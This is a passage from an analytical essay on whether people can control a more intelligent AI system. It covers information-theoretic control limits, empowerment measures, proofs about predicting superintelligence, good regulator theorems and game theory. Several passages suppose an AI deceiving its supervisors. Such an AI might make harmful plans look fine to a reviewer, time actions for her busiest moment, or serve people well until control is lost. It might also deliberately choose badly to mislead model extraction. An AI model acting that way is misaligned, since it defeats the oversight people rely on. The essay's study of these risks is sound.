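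Their longer paper also covers a player who can misread the coin. If she misreads it one time in ten, she gains 0.53 bits and the coin still shows tails a tenth of the time. If she misreads it half the time, looking doesn't help. If she misreads it every time, the uncertainty again falls to zero, but the coin always ends up tails, which is the side she doesn't want. Touchette and Lloyd therefore treat reducing entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

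The model merges the controller's sensor with its actuator, so C is the action it selects, and only the information reflected in that action counts. Suppose a supervisor reads all of an AI system's logs but can only sort them into "looks fine" and "looks odd", and acts on that. Her decision has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit about the system, however long the logs are. If the system can produce both harmless and harmful logs that look fine to her, her decision carries less. A controller that understands little of what it sees therefore gains little from feedback, and more data doesn't help unless it leads to different actions.

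Such a controller can still take actions that don't require information about the system's state. If the player may replace the coin with a new one laid heads up, she doesn't need to see the old one. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a hand brake, which works without information about the state of the car. Cutting a machine's power works in the same way, though it only lets people stop the machine, not direct what it does.

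Some systems also create new uncertainty, so their controllers need a steady supply of information for as long as they operate. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple equation, the logistic map, whose values jump chaotically between 0 and 1. At one setting, small errors grow by about half at every step. Holding the value within a given interval then takes at least 0.6 bits of new information per step, which requires measurements about a third finer than the interval. Their controller, switched on at step 50, kept the value close to 0.74. When they switched it off at step 150, the value began jumping again at once.

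### Empowerment, a measure of effect

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to it, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between the two that any way of choosing the actions could produce. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same next state. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about, so a visitor in a corridor with eight unlocked doors has 3 bits of empowerment.

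Empowerment measures effect, in this report's sense, because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which more effect comes with less control. A person has four possible goals, and a robot decides which of two interfaces she gets. The first is a board of seven switches that do nothing for any of her goals. In each of three steps she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second lets her reach any one of the four goals at any one of the three steps, or none, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot instructed to maximise her empowerment would therefore give her the switches.

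A measure by Heitzig and Potham ranks the interfaces in the opposite order. It takes the probability that the person would attain each goal if she pursued it, raises these probabilities to a fixed power, adds them and takes the logarithm. The second interface scores 2 bits, because she is certain to attain whichever of the four goals she pursues, and the switchboard scores minus infinity. It comes much closer to measuring control, though it depends on a list of goals that somebody has to draw up. It also counts a goal she can reach once, whether or not she could keep it.

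The two kinds of measure rank states differently even when there are no useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states twice, once by empowerment and once by a score that is higher when the goals are more attainable. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order.

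Measuring control in bits can also mislead when actions are connected to the wrong outcomes. Suppose a drinks machine gives coffee to everyone who presses tea and tea to everyone who presses coffee. An observer could tell from each cup what the customer had wanted, but no customer would get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that swapping outcomes in this way leaves the information between goals and results unchanged while reducing the chance of success to zero. Their result assumes that the person's behaviour stays fixed. A real customer would notice the swap and soon regain control by pressing the other button, unless someone kept swapping the wires.

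### What this implies for a more intelligent system

A more intelligent system can do a wider range of things than the people in charge of it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by Yampolskiy, lists uncontrollability, requisite variety and the Touchette–Lloyd bound among the results that bear on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents in companies, argues that the variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents and tools, while human cognitive variety is fixed. It concludes that unaided oversight fails for mathematical reasons rather than because of poor management.

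Suppose an agent makes ten calls in sequence, each to any of 20 software tools. It has about ten trillion possible sequences, or 43 bits, while its supervisor can only approve or reject, which is 1 bit. She can still block every sequence, because rejecting any of them has the same outcome, that nothing happens. Rejection therefore breaks an assumption of Ashby's bound, that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances (here, two tool sequences). If that assumption held, she could at best halve the number of outcomes.

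The drawback is that she cancels the good plans along with the bad. To approve only the good ones, she has to tell the two apart, so what she can achieve depends on how much she can learn about each plan. An argument from variety alone therefore proves less than *The CASE Framework* claims. Her difficulty is mainly a lack of information, and it worsens as the plans become harder for her to judge.

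She can also take away options. If only three of the 20 tools can send money outside the company, the company can remove those three. No sequence of the other 17 will then send money out, provided they cannot do so indirectly. But people want a clever system because it can respond to the world in more ways than they can. The investor's program is useful because it can react to the market in ways she would not have thought of, and if she limited it to options she could check herself, she might as well trade by herself. Restriction works best where the useful options are different from those that could do harm.

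Another remedy is to increase the supervisor's variety. The management theorist Stafford Beer recommended this for organisations, along with reducing the variety that reaches the manager. *The CASE Framework* applies his idea to AI by having software sort the agents' actions, summarise them and pass only the exceptions to a person. The paper adds that the supervisor needs enough capacity for the busiest moment, not just on average. This is sound advice, since an agent that wanted to get something past her would wait for that moment. But a supervisor who sees only summaries cannot learn more about the agents than the summaries contain. If the summarising software is itself a capable AI system, she has to control that as well, so Turney's worry about setting wolves to watch wolves applies here too.

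The most promising reply, to my mind's plain arithmetic, is also the oldest one in engineering: regulate only what matters.

The ferryman cannot land at the same stage every day. But if he only needs to avoid a weir at stage 8, he has to steer only when the current is strongest, and two responses are enough. Likewise, the householder has complete control of the average temperature. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this into the measure of empowerment by counting only an agent's effect on the parts of the state it seeks to control. By this measure, the householder has no empowerment over the difference between her rooms' temperatures but a good deal over their sum.

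The sum of the temperatures was easy to steer because its next value depended only on its present value and the heater. In the draughty house it also depends on the difference between the two temperatures, so she has to know both to set the sum accurately. A coarse quantity must also capture what people care about. A sum of 40 could mean two comfortable rooms, or one at 40 and one at 0. A company might hold an AI system exactly to its budget without controlling what it buys. Whether humans could control a superintelligence in this way depends on whether a short list of measurable quantities covers what they need, and nobody has produced such a list.

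### Where an opponent breaks the assumptions

All these results describe a system whose rules stay the same while the controller acts on it. Kalman's test takes A and B as fixed and known. Ashby's table is complete before anyone moves, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* assumes throughout that outside considerations have already settled the goal. Touchette and Lloyd's bound, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes, concerns a single action with feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the bound from entropy to other measures of cost. But Touchette and Lloyd left controllers with memory, learning and adaptation to future research.

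Suppose the householder's son has an air conditioner in the bedroom that can heat or cool it by any amount. It adds w degrees to the bedroom alone, so the difference between the rooms now follows d′ = ½·d + w. He controls the difference completely and she has no control over it, although her heater reaches both rooms and his machine only one. Who controls the sum depends on who moves last, even though the ranks of the matrices are the same in either order. If she goes second, she can supply w/2 less and get the sum she wants. If he goes second, he can undo whatever she did.

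The order of moves also matters for the ferryman. If he sees the current before he chooses, his rule keeps him to four stages however it flows, even if an enemy upstream controls it with a sluice. If the enemy can wait until he has chosen, the ferryman's choice can't depend on the current, and he may end up at any of eight stages.

Entropy is a poor measure of control against an opponent. An enemy who wants the ferry to go over the weir sends the strongest current whenever the ferryman has decided to drift. If the ferryman always drifts, the ferry always goes over the weir, so the outcome has zero entropy even though it is the one he fears. Averaging over many disturbances is useful for weather, whose disturbances aren't chosen to defeat the controller, but a controller facing an opponent has to survive the worst case.

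An opponent can also interfere with what the controller learns. Suppose a supervisor finds from past records that whether a plan looks odd to her gives her half a bit of information about whether it is harmful. An AI system that learned what looks odd to her could make its harmful plans look fine. Her judgement would then give her no information, though she might go on trusting it, because her records would be accurate but no longer relevant. The same problem arises with the drinks machine whose wires someone keeps swapping.

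Requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues count among their four conditions for being in control, is therefore necessary against an opponent but not sufficient. The controller also needs to know what it is responding to while it still has time to affect the outcome. A machine that works thousands of times faster than its supervisor can usually wait for her move before choosing its own. A party that can predict the other's move gains the same advantage, because it can prepare its reply in advance.

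## The argument from prediction, and whether the less intelligent can predict the more intelligent

One argument that people cannot control machines more intelligent than themselves starts from the advantage of knowing an opponent's move in advance. It runs as follows:

1. Intelligence includes the ability to foresee the effects of actions.
2. The more intelligent of two parties therefore predicts the other better than the other predicts it.
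3. The party that predicts the other better can steer it or forestall it.
4. So the less intelligent party cannot stay in control.

One party has a predictive advantage over another if it predicts the other's behaviour better than the other predicts its own. According to premise 2, the more intelligent party has this advantage, and according to premise 3, the advantage gives that party control.

The fuller form of the argument starts with two agents who want different things and can use any means to get them. People have won such conflicts with every other species because they can predict the results of their actions, which lets them set traps and make guns. A machine might one day surpass people at prediction by as much as people surpass mice. If it foresaw that people hand over money and decisions to systems that serve them well, it could serve them well, without showing any hostility,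 until they could no longer take anything back.

The argument also assumes that the machine and its owners are in conflict. A machine that had only goals its owners shared would have no reason to use its advantage against them. But their control would then fail the test of opposition, because it would last only as long as the machine's goals matched theirs.

Few guests on one popular podcast make this argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning about AI risk from Lex Fridman's interviews, released between 2018 and 2026. His guests reached 106 pessimistic conclusions about risks to humanity's survival. Only four speakers, in six chains of reasoning, argued that a more intelligent machine could predict and exploit people, who would then lose control of it. Twelve speakers, in fourteen chains, argued instead that machines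 would have goals that leave no place for people. These counts are rough because software also grouped the chains. Even Yampolskiy, who has tried to prove that people cannot predict a superintelligence, used a different argument on the podcast. He compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require complex software to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute for any agent that does well in many environments, since nobody could list in advance the right response to everything that might happen in a war or a market. Premise 2 is easier to dispute, and several writers have tried to prove the part of it about people's ability to predict machines.

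### Two proofs by contradiction

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false. *On Controllability of AI* repeats this proof word for word.

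Yampolskiy's proof shows at most that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Suppose the world chess champion is in check and has only one legal move. A beginner who knows the rules can predict that move with certainty without being able to play as well as he does. Someone who could predict his move in every possible position could play as well as he does, by making the moves she predicts. Yampolskiy accepts that people might still predict a superintelligence better than chance, and his proof doesn't rule out their being right 99 times in 100. Whether that would be good enough depends on what happens when they are wrong.

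Accurate prediction doesn't always take intelligence. A clerk who didn't know how to play chess could predict a chess program's next move by working through its instructions by hand, though he would need access to those instructions.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a more detailed version of the proof in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. The agent uses a model of its environment to estimate how much reward each course of action will eventually bring. These estimates are its value function, and they determine how it acts. To predict what the agent will do, an observer has to know its present state, its model and its value function. A more intelligent agent has a better model, so the observer has more to know. According to the paper, prediction becomes impossible once the gap in intelligence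 is large enough, because a worse model would have to predict a better one accurately, which is a contradiction.

This version usefully treats the difficulty as a matter of degree, so it applies to systems well short of superintelligence. But there is no contradiction, because "worse" and "better" describe each model as a whole. Suppose a physicist can answer 90 out of 100 questions, and the doorman of her building can answer 60. His 60 may include when she will leave for work. He can predict that without knowing any physics, because her knowledge of physics doesn't affect when she leaves, but he would need physics to predict what she will write in her next paper.

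The paper considers the reply that a less intelligent agent might have a simpler or faster way of predicting. It answers that a more intelligent agent will usually have faced more pressure to be fast and simple, and that artificial neural networks already run much faster than brains. This is a good reason to think that such an agent would calculate faster than people. But the doorman can predict when the physicist will leave without calculating faster, because he has watched the physicist leave at eight o'clock for years.

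An agent with a better model can even be easier to predict. Anyone with a pencil can work out that a calculator will give 408 for 17 × 24, whereas a child who is still learning to multiply might give many different answers. A passenger with a map can predict the route of a taxi driver who knows the town, but not that of a lost tourist. Competent agents tend to give right answers, so anyone who can find the right answer can predict them. Prediction becomes difficult again when the observer can't find the right answer, which is when people most want a machine's help.

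Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that an agent's behaviour surprises an observer in proportion to the difference in their intelligence. The calculator and the child don't fit this rule. A case he quotes from Arbital doesn't fit it either, in which a system less competent than people is still unpredictable because it searches among options that people handle badly.

### Moves and results

Yampolskiy notes that the makers of Deep Blue could not predict its next move, only that it would try to win, and it did win. Chess ratings show how much easier it can be to predict the result than the moves. Under the standard formula, a player rated 800 points above his opponent has an expected score of about 99%. A club player facing a champion rated that far above her can therefore be almost certain of the result, although she may have little idea which of his thirty or so legal moves he will choose.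 With an even wider gap, she would probably be better at predicting the result and worse at predicting his moves.

Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who said that writers run into a problem whenever they try to imagine an intelligence greater than their own. A similar pattern occurs in systems with no intelligence. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some of these grids, nobody can work out the details without running every step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some such grids.

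Premise 2 therefore does not hold for the result of the chess game. Both players expect the champion to win, so neither has a predictive advantage. Foresight won't save the club player from losing, but it would help someone who is choosing a champion to play for them. People deciding whether to use a capable AI system are in the same position as the person choosing a champion, provided that the system works on their behalf.

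Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on the risks of advanced AI, object that predicting a system's results requires knowing its goal. Everyone knew that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, was playing to win, but they argue that the goals of other systems are much harder to know. Some theories define an agent's goal as whatever it tends to bring about, so that rabbits want carrots in the sense that they eat them. An observer would then have to know the agent's behaviour before she could know its goal. If a system acquires its goal in training, she can't be sure what it has learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to prefer red floors, and may start painting the ground once it gets red paint. Engineers could avoid the problem if they could write a goal directly into a system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a fantasy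 for the kinds of system most likely to become generally intelligent.

The charge of circularity goes too far. Someone who has watched a rabbit eat for years can reasonably predict what it will eat tomorrow, whatever a goal ultimately is. The robot example is a much better objection. As long as there is no paint in the maze, both goals produce the same behaviour, so watching the robot there can't show which goal it has. Its owner will predict its behaviour well until it gets a new option. More intelligent systems are likely to find more such options for themselves.

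*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* points out that mistakes about the goal also do more harm when the system is more capable. Suppose the investor's program measures risk by how much a price has moved over the past few years. A mediocre program that looked for high returns at low measured risk might buy ordinary shares, and the measure would do no harm. A brilliant one might find investments that pay well and whose prices hardly move until the year they collapse. The better the program is at pursuing its measure, the more accurately the investor has to know how that measure differs from what she wants.

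The same paper holds that she has given up control if she predicts only the goal and not the actions. But the passenger with an obedient chauffeur controls where she goes even if she can't foresee which streets he will take. Knowing his present goal wouldn't give her this control if he might refuse a new one.

Observers can sometimes predict a little about a system's behavior without knowing its goal. Arbital describes a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry power without knowing what the power is for, because energy is useful for nearly any purpose. Bostrom, in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied to Vinge that the laws of physics at least exclude some futures. Such predictions are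 too general to determine what a system will do on a given day, but a supervisor can use them to decide what to watch. If nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, she should look closely at requests for either.

The better an observer knows a domain, the more she can rule out about what a more intelligent agent could do in it. Chemists can be confident that no mind, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Nobody knows human psychology well enough to say with the same confidence what a clever speaker could not persuade people to do. Arbital also notes that people of the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth, although both were the same species. They differed mostly in accumulated knowledge, so the example supports a claim about knowledge better than one about intelligence.

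### Mathematical limits on prediction

Some limits on prediction are theorems and do not depend on analogies with chess players. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complex a predictor has to be. In his set-up, a hidden program prints an endless series of 0s and 1s, and the predictor guesses each symbol from those before it. The predictor succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. It has unlimited time, memory and data. Complexity, written K, is again the length of the shortest program that does the job. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every series of complexity up to n, then

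K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. A predictor for all series up to a high complexity must therefore be highly complex itself.

The proof uses a contrarian, a program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each guess. Suppose a predictor begins by guessing 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last symbol will come up again. The contrarian prints 1, so the predictor guesses 1, so the contrarian prints 0, and so on. The result is the simple alternating series 1, 0, 1, 0, and this predictor gets every symbol wrong. Since the contrarian is only slightly longer than the predictor it contains, every predictor fails on some series hardly more complex than itself. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the contrarian can print whichever symbol the predictor assigns the lower probability.

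This result concerns predictors that must handle every series up to a given complexity, so it doesn't prove that a simple mind cannot predict one particular complex system, which is all a supervisor has to do. Legg shows that any single series a program can print has a predictor hardly more complex than the series, and that sometimes a much simpler one is enough. For example, a program that prints the same million random digits over and over must contain all million digits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn to predict them. Legg also proved that at every level of complexity some series have no such shortcut. The theorem doesn't settle whether a superintelligence's behaviour would resemble the series that have a shortcut or those that don't.

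The contrarian can also prove a much more intelligent predictor wrong if it hears the prediction first. A child could not run a copy of a superintelligence in her head, but if it told her that she was about to choose the apple juice, she could choose the milk. A party with a predictive advantage may therefore have to keep its predictions secret, just as a supervisor may have to keep her tests secret from the system she supervises.

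*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) considers devices that try to predict each other. Each device can start in various settings and ends by answering yes or no. One device infers another if, for either question about the other's answer ("Will it be yes?" or "Will it be no?"), it has a setting that guarantees a correct reply. Wolpert proved that two devices cannot each infer the other if each can start in any of its settings, whatever setting the other starts in.

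Two forecasters, Ann and Bob, show why. Each publishes an answer at noon. If Ann can infer Bob, she has a setting for the question "Will Bob say yes?", which makes her answer the same as his. If Bob can infer Ann, he has a setting for "Will Ann say no?", which makes his answer the opposite of hers. Write 1 for yes and −1 for no, with a for Ann's answer and b for Bob's. On a day when they use these two settings,

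a = b and b = −a

so a = −a, which is true of neither 1 nor −1. At least one of them therefore cannot be an infallible predictor of the other.

Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can predict the other's answer whatever setting the other starts in. No two devices can do this to each other, even if their settings are not independent.

These results hold whatever the devices' computing power and whatever the laws of physics, so they don't show which of the two fails. A person and a superintelligence cannot both predict each other infallibly, but the theorem doesn't rule out either one doing so alone. The theorem also concerns only guaranteed success, so Ann and Bob can each be right about the other on most days, as long as their questions seldom clash.

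Wolpert also proved that every device has some yes-or-no question that it cannot be sure of answering correctly, so even a superintelligence could not infallibly predict everything. But he says such limits often don't matter, because people usually care about particular questions, and for any particular question there is some possible device that can answer it.

### Undecidability and programs that people can check

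Other limits come from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt or run for ever. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites in support of unpredictability, extends this result to nearly any question about what a program will do, such as whether it will ever print a given output.

In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to safety, in an argument that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise. An AI system could run whatever program it receives and start hurting people if that program halts. A general method for determining whether AI systems are safe could then be used to determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible. So no method can sort all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe ones.

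The same argument would apply to calculators. Someone could write a program that behaves like a calculator only if some other program halts, so no general method can recognise every calculator. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that engineers still build reliable calculators. They cite a reply by Sevilla and Burden (2021) that a safety test could still work for the many systems whose harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary programs. An engineer who wants a program she can check writes one whose structure lets her prove what she needs to know, rather than picking one at random from all possible programs. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people can verify the source code of a fixed tic-tac-toe program and control it completely.

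Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the reply covers advanced AI. They say that an intelligent system can plausibly simulate any program, and that language models with external memory already can. They conclude that engineers must find reliable ways to build highly intelligent systems that lack this ability. But a system that can run any program can still have some properties that are easy to prove. Suppose a machine runs whatever code it receives, and a separate final step cuts its output to 100 characters. No general method can determine what it will print, but the output will never exceed 100 characters. If a timer also stops the machine after a million steps, an observer can run any given code to find out whether it finishes in that time.

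The greater obstacle is defining safety as precisely as a limit of 100 characters. Proving that a message stays within that limit gives no assurance about its effect on the reader, since 100 characters are enough for a password or a lie. Undecidability also applies to a superintelligence, which could not determine for every program that people write whether it will halt, so these theorems give it no predictive advantage over humans.

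Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give an argument meant to apply to a single system. Suppose people had a simple method for predicting with certainty whether a system's behaviour would be safe. A sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself and would then know the result of its own deliberation before it had deliberated. They think this is impossible, because an agent has to weigh its reasons to find out where they lead. But a safety test has to predict only that the result will fall within a certain range. A chess program that considers only legal moves is certain to choose a legal one, and anyone can know this before it starts searching, though it still has to search to find out which move to make. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that their argument doesn't rule out predictions that are merely probable. Without thinking it over, a person can be fairly confident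 that she won't have ice cream for dinner. But they argue that when humanity's survival is at stake, such a prediction needs a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to get one for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent.

Yampolskiy draws the broader conclusion that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control this could also control simpler systems. He is right about that, but even a proof that nobody can control a system that rewrites itself would leave open whether people could control one that can't rewrite itself. Yampolskiy quotes a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. He also grants that some control is probably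 possible in some situations, but he expects it to be insufficient in most cases, because he thinks anything less than complete safety is too little when humanity could die out. That judgement about acceptable risk doesn't follow from the limits on prediction.

### Who knows more about whom

Premise 2 compares two parties, but the attempted proofs concern only whether the less intelligent can predict the more intelligent. If people and a machine could not predict each other, neither would have an advantage. A more intelligent party can also be bad at predicting a less intelligent one. A chess champion may find a beginner's blunders harder to foresee than another champion's best moves, though he will probably still beat the beginner.

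Greater intelligence should still help a party learn more from what it observes, so premise 2 is plausible when both parties have observed about the same amount, but they seldom have. People have published a great deal about how people think and behave, and a system trained on it starts with a detailed record of them. There is no comparable record of a new system, and its makers may change it every few months, so outsiders have little past behaviour to go on. The makers may also be able to inspect the system or run copies of it. The investor knows her program from its proposals and monthly statements, while the program may have records of how a million other investors behaved when prices fell. It probably predicts her better than she predicts it, but this may be due more to the records than to its intelligence.

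## Whether better prediction gives control

Even if the investor's program predicts her choices better than she predicts its choices, the argument from prediction still needs premise 3, that predicting better lets one party steer or forestall the other. The converse, that controlling something requires a model of it, has better support, but it doesn't imply that having a model is enough for control.

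### Whether control requires a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, tried to prove that a regulator has to model whatever it regulates. One of their examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary, and the hunter succeeds if he adjusts his aim to them so that the shot still hits. Conant and Ashby measure success by how little entropy remains in the outcome. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds the same way to the same state of the system.

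The ferryman who had two responses to eight currents illustrates the proof. If he sometimes drifts and sometimes steers in current 4, he lands sometimes at stage 4 and sometimes at stage 3. He could reduce the uncertainty about where he lands by always choosing whichever of the two stages he already uses more. An optimal ferryman therefore always lands at the same stage in a given current. If two responses to a current led to the same stage, he could drop one without changing where he lands, so the simplest optimal rule pairs each current with a single response. Conant and Ashby call such a pairing a model of the system.

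Most people expect more from a model than a pairing of states with responses. The ferryman's rule, to drift in odd-numbered currents and steer in even-numbered ones, contains almost no information about the river. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, writes that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He notes that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied out the state would count as a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the pairing may assign the same response to every state, as when a watchman locks all the doors whatever he hears. Conant and Ashby themselves granted that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex.

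The theorem also does not require the outcome to be good. If a ferry goes over the weir every time, the outcome has no entropy. A reader of Wentworth's post made the same objection, using the example of streets that are certain to fill with garbage once the cleaner gives up. Wentworth replied that one can redefine the outcome so that less entropy means more of what one wants, but he agreed that the original proof does not cover this.

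Wentworth's own version adds a condition that makes a model necessary. The regulator must store information before it knows which of many possible tasks the information will be needed for. Suppose a scout looks over a valley in the morning and reports to his commander at night. If she will ask only whether the bridge is standing, he can remember just that. If she might ask anything that bears on the next day's battle, he has to remember everything that could change one of his answers. Wentworth proved that under this condition, a regulator that performs optimally and stores as little as possible must store exactly what its observations imply about the state of the system.

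Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can describe any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. A regulator counts as successful if, from some starting point, it keeps things within acceptable limits for ever. But the beliefs depend on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator, and they may be trivial. For example, a wedge that holds a door open is a successful regulator, and the only belief an observer needs to ascribe to it is that the door is open.

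Richens and colleagues get a more substantial result by considering agents that can reach many different goals. Their world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent may be far from perfect, but its chance of reaching any of these goals must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that anyone who sees how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its world. If P is the true probability of some change, the estimate is off by at most

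√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent handles 51 sub-goals as well as possible, its choices reveal a probability of one half to within 0.1. If it succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, its choices reveal that probability to within 0.2 with 51 sub-goals and to within 0.1 with 201.

The method is to offer the agent a choice. For example, a robot might have a lever that lights a lamp with some unknown probability. It must pull the lever 50 times, aiming to light the lamp either at most k times or more than k times, and signal beforehand which it will attempt. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. If its choice changes when k is about 35, the lamp must light about 70% of the time. The robot's choices depend on this probability, even if it never calculated it.

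Agents whose goals all end with their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract a model from the choices of such agents. Even agents with longer goals need not have learned about rare events. But the theorem's result seems to hold even when agents fall short of its assumptions. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to worlds that the agent sees only in part.

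An agent that can reach many distant goals must have a model of its world, and if people can affect those goals, the model has to include them to some extent. Richens and colleagues hope this will also help supervisors, who could extract a capable system's model and use it to check the system's plans. Their method needs only the system's choices, but it assumes the system is trying to reach each goal it is given. A system could mislead its supervisors by choosing badly on purpose.

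The party that sets the target also doesn't have to be the one with the model, as the passenger with an obedient chauffeur shows.

### What a forecaster still lacks

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot cause, prevent or delay one, because they have no means of moving the Moon. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, assume in their theorem that an agent can get from any state of its world to any other through some series of actions. The theorem therefore can't be used to show the converse, that an agent with a good model will reach its goals.

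A forecaster also needs enough time to act. A driver may correctly predict that the truck ahead is about to tip over and still hit it because she can't stop in time. Someone also has to choose a goal, which a forecast doesn't provide. A weather service may predict rain better than any farmer, but if it had aircraft that could bring rain, somebody would still have to decide whose fields to water.

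When all these conditions are met, a forecast can give one party power over another. In 1504 Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders no longer wanted to feed his crew. According to his son, Columbus knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming, told the islanders it would be a sign of God's anger, and got food from them when it happened. He could not affect the Moon, but he could talk to the islanders, had a few days to prepare, and knew what he wanted from them. The trick would have failed if the islanders had also been able to predict the eclipse.

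### Matching pennies

Game theory shows more exactly what a predictive advantage is worth. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The first player wins 1 point from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player can predict the second's choice 70% of the time, he gains an average of 0.4 points a round (0.7 − 0.3), or 40 over 100 rounds.

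He makes this profit by adapting to her habits, without changing anything she does, so he exploits her but doesn't control her. Premise 3 is easier to believe if one doesn't distinguish exploitation from control.

She can also end his profit by tossing her coin instead of choosing a side. He will then match her half the time whatever he does, and gain nothing on average. She doesn't have to understand him, and this works however intelligent he is, as long as he can't see how the coin lands before he moves.

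Randomising removes only the advantage that comes from prediction. Suppose a guard can watch one of two houses each night, and a thief visits one and empties it unless she is there. One house holds three gold coins, the other holds one, and the owners replace what he takes. If she always watches the richer house, he takes one coin a night from the other. If she watches the richer house on three nights in four, picked at random, he gets ¾ of a coin a night on average from either house (3 × ¼ or 1 × ¾), and predicting her better won't get him more. The owners still lose that ¾ of a coin a night because she can't be in two places at once.

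Randomness also leads to worse decisions when a choice matters for reasons other than unpredictability. The investor could pick at random which of her program's trades to examine closely, so the program could not prepare for her checks. But if she tossed a coin to decide which proposals to accept, she would accept about half of the bad ones.

### Chicken

In some games a predictive advantage harms the party that has it. In Chicken, two drivers, Clara and David, head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or keep going. The table gives Clara's payoff first and David's second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

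| | David swerves | David goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Clara swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Clara goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Clara can foresee what David will do, and David knows that she can. If he decides to swerve, she will go straight, because she prefers 4 to 3, and he will get 2. If he decides to go straight, she will swerve, because she prefers 2 to 1, and he will get 4. So he goes straight. Clara predicts this correctly and swerves, getting 2 while he gets 4. The political scientist Steven Brams called this result the paradox of omniscience.

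The economist Thomas Schelling explained the principle behind it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom to choose, as long as the other side sees him do it. For example, a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window leaves it to the other driver to avoid the crash. David doesn't have to give up any freedom, because Clara foresees his decision and treats it as already fixed.

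This can happen even if Clara is sometimes wrong. If she is right 70% of the time and acts on every prediction, David gets 3.1 on average by going straight and 2.3 by swerving. When he goes straight, she averages only 1.7, since she sometimes expects him to swerve and crashes into him.

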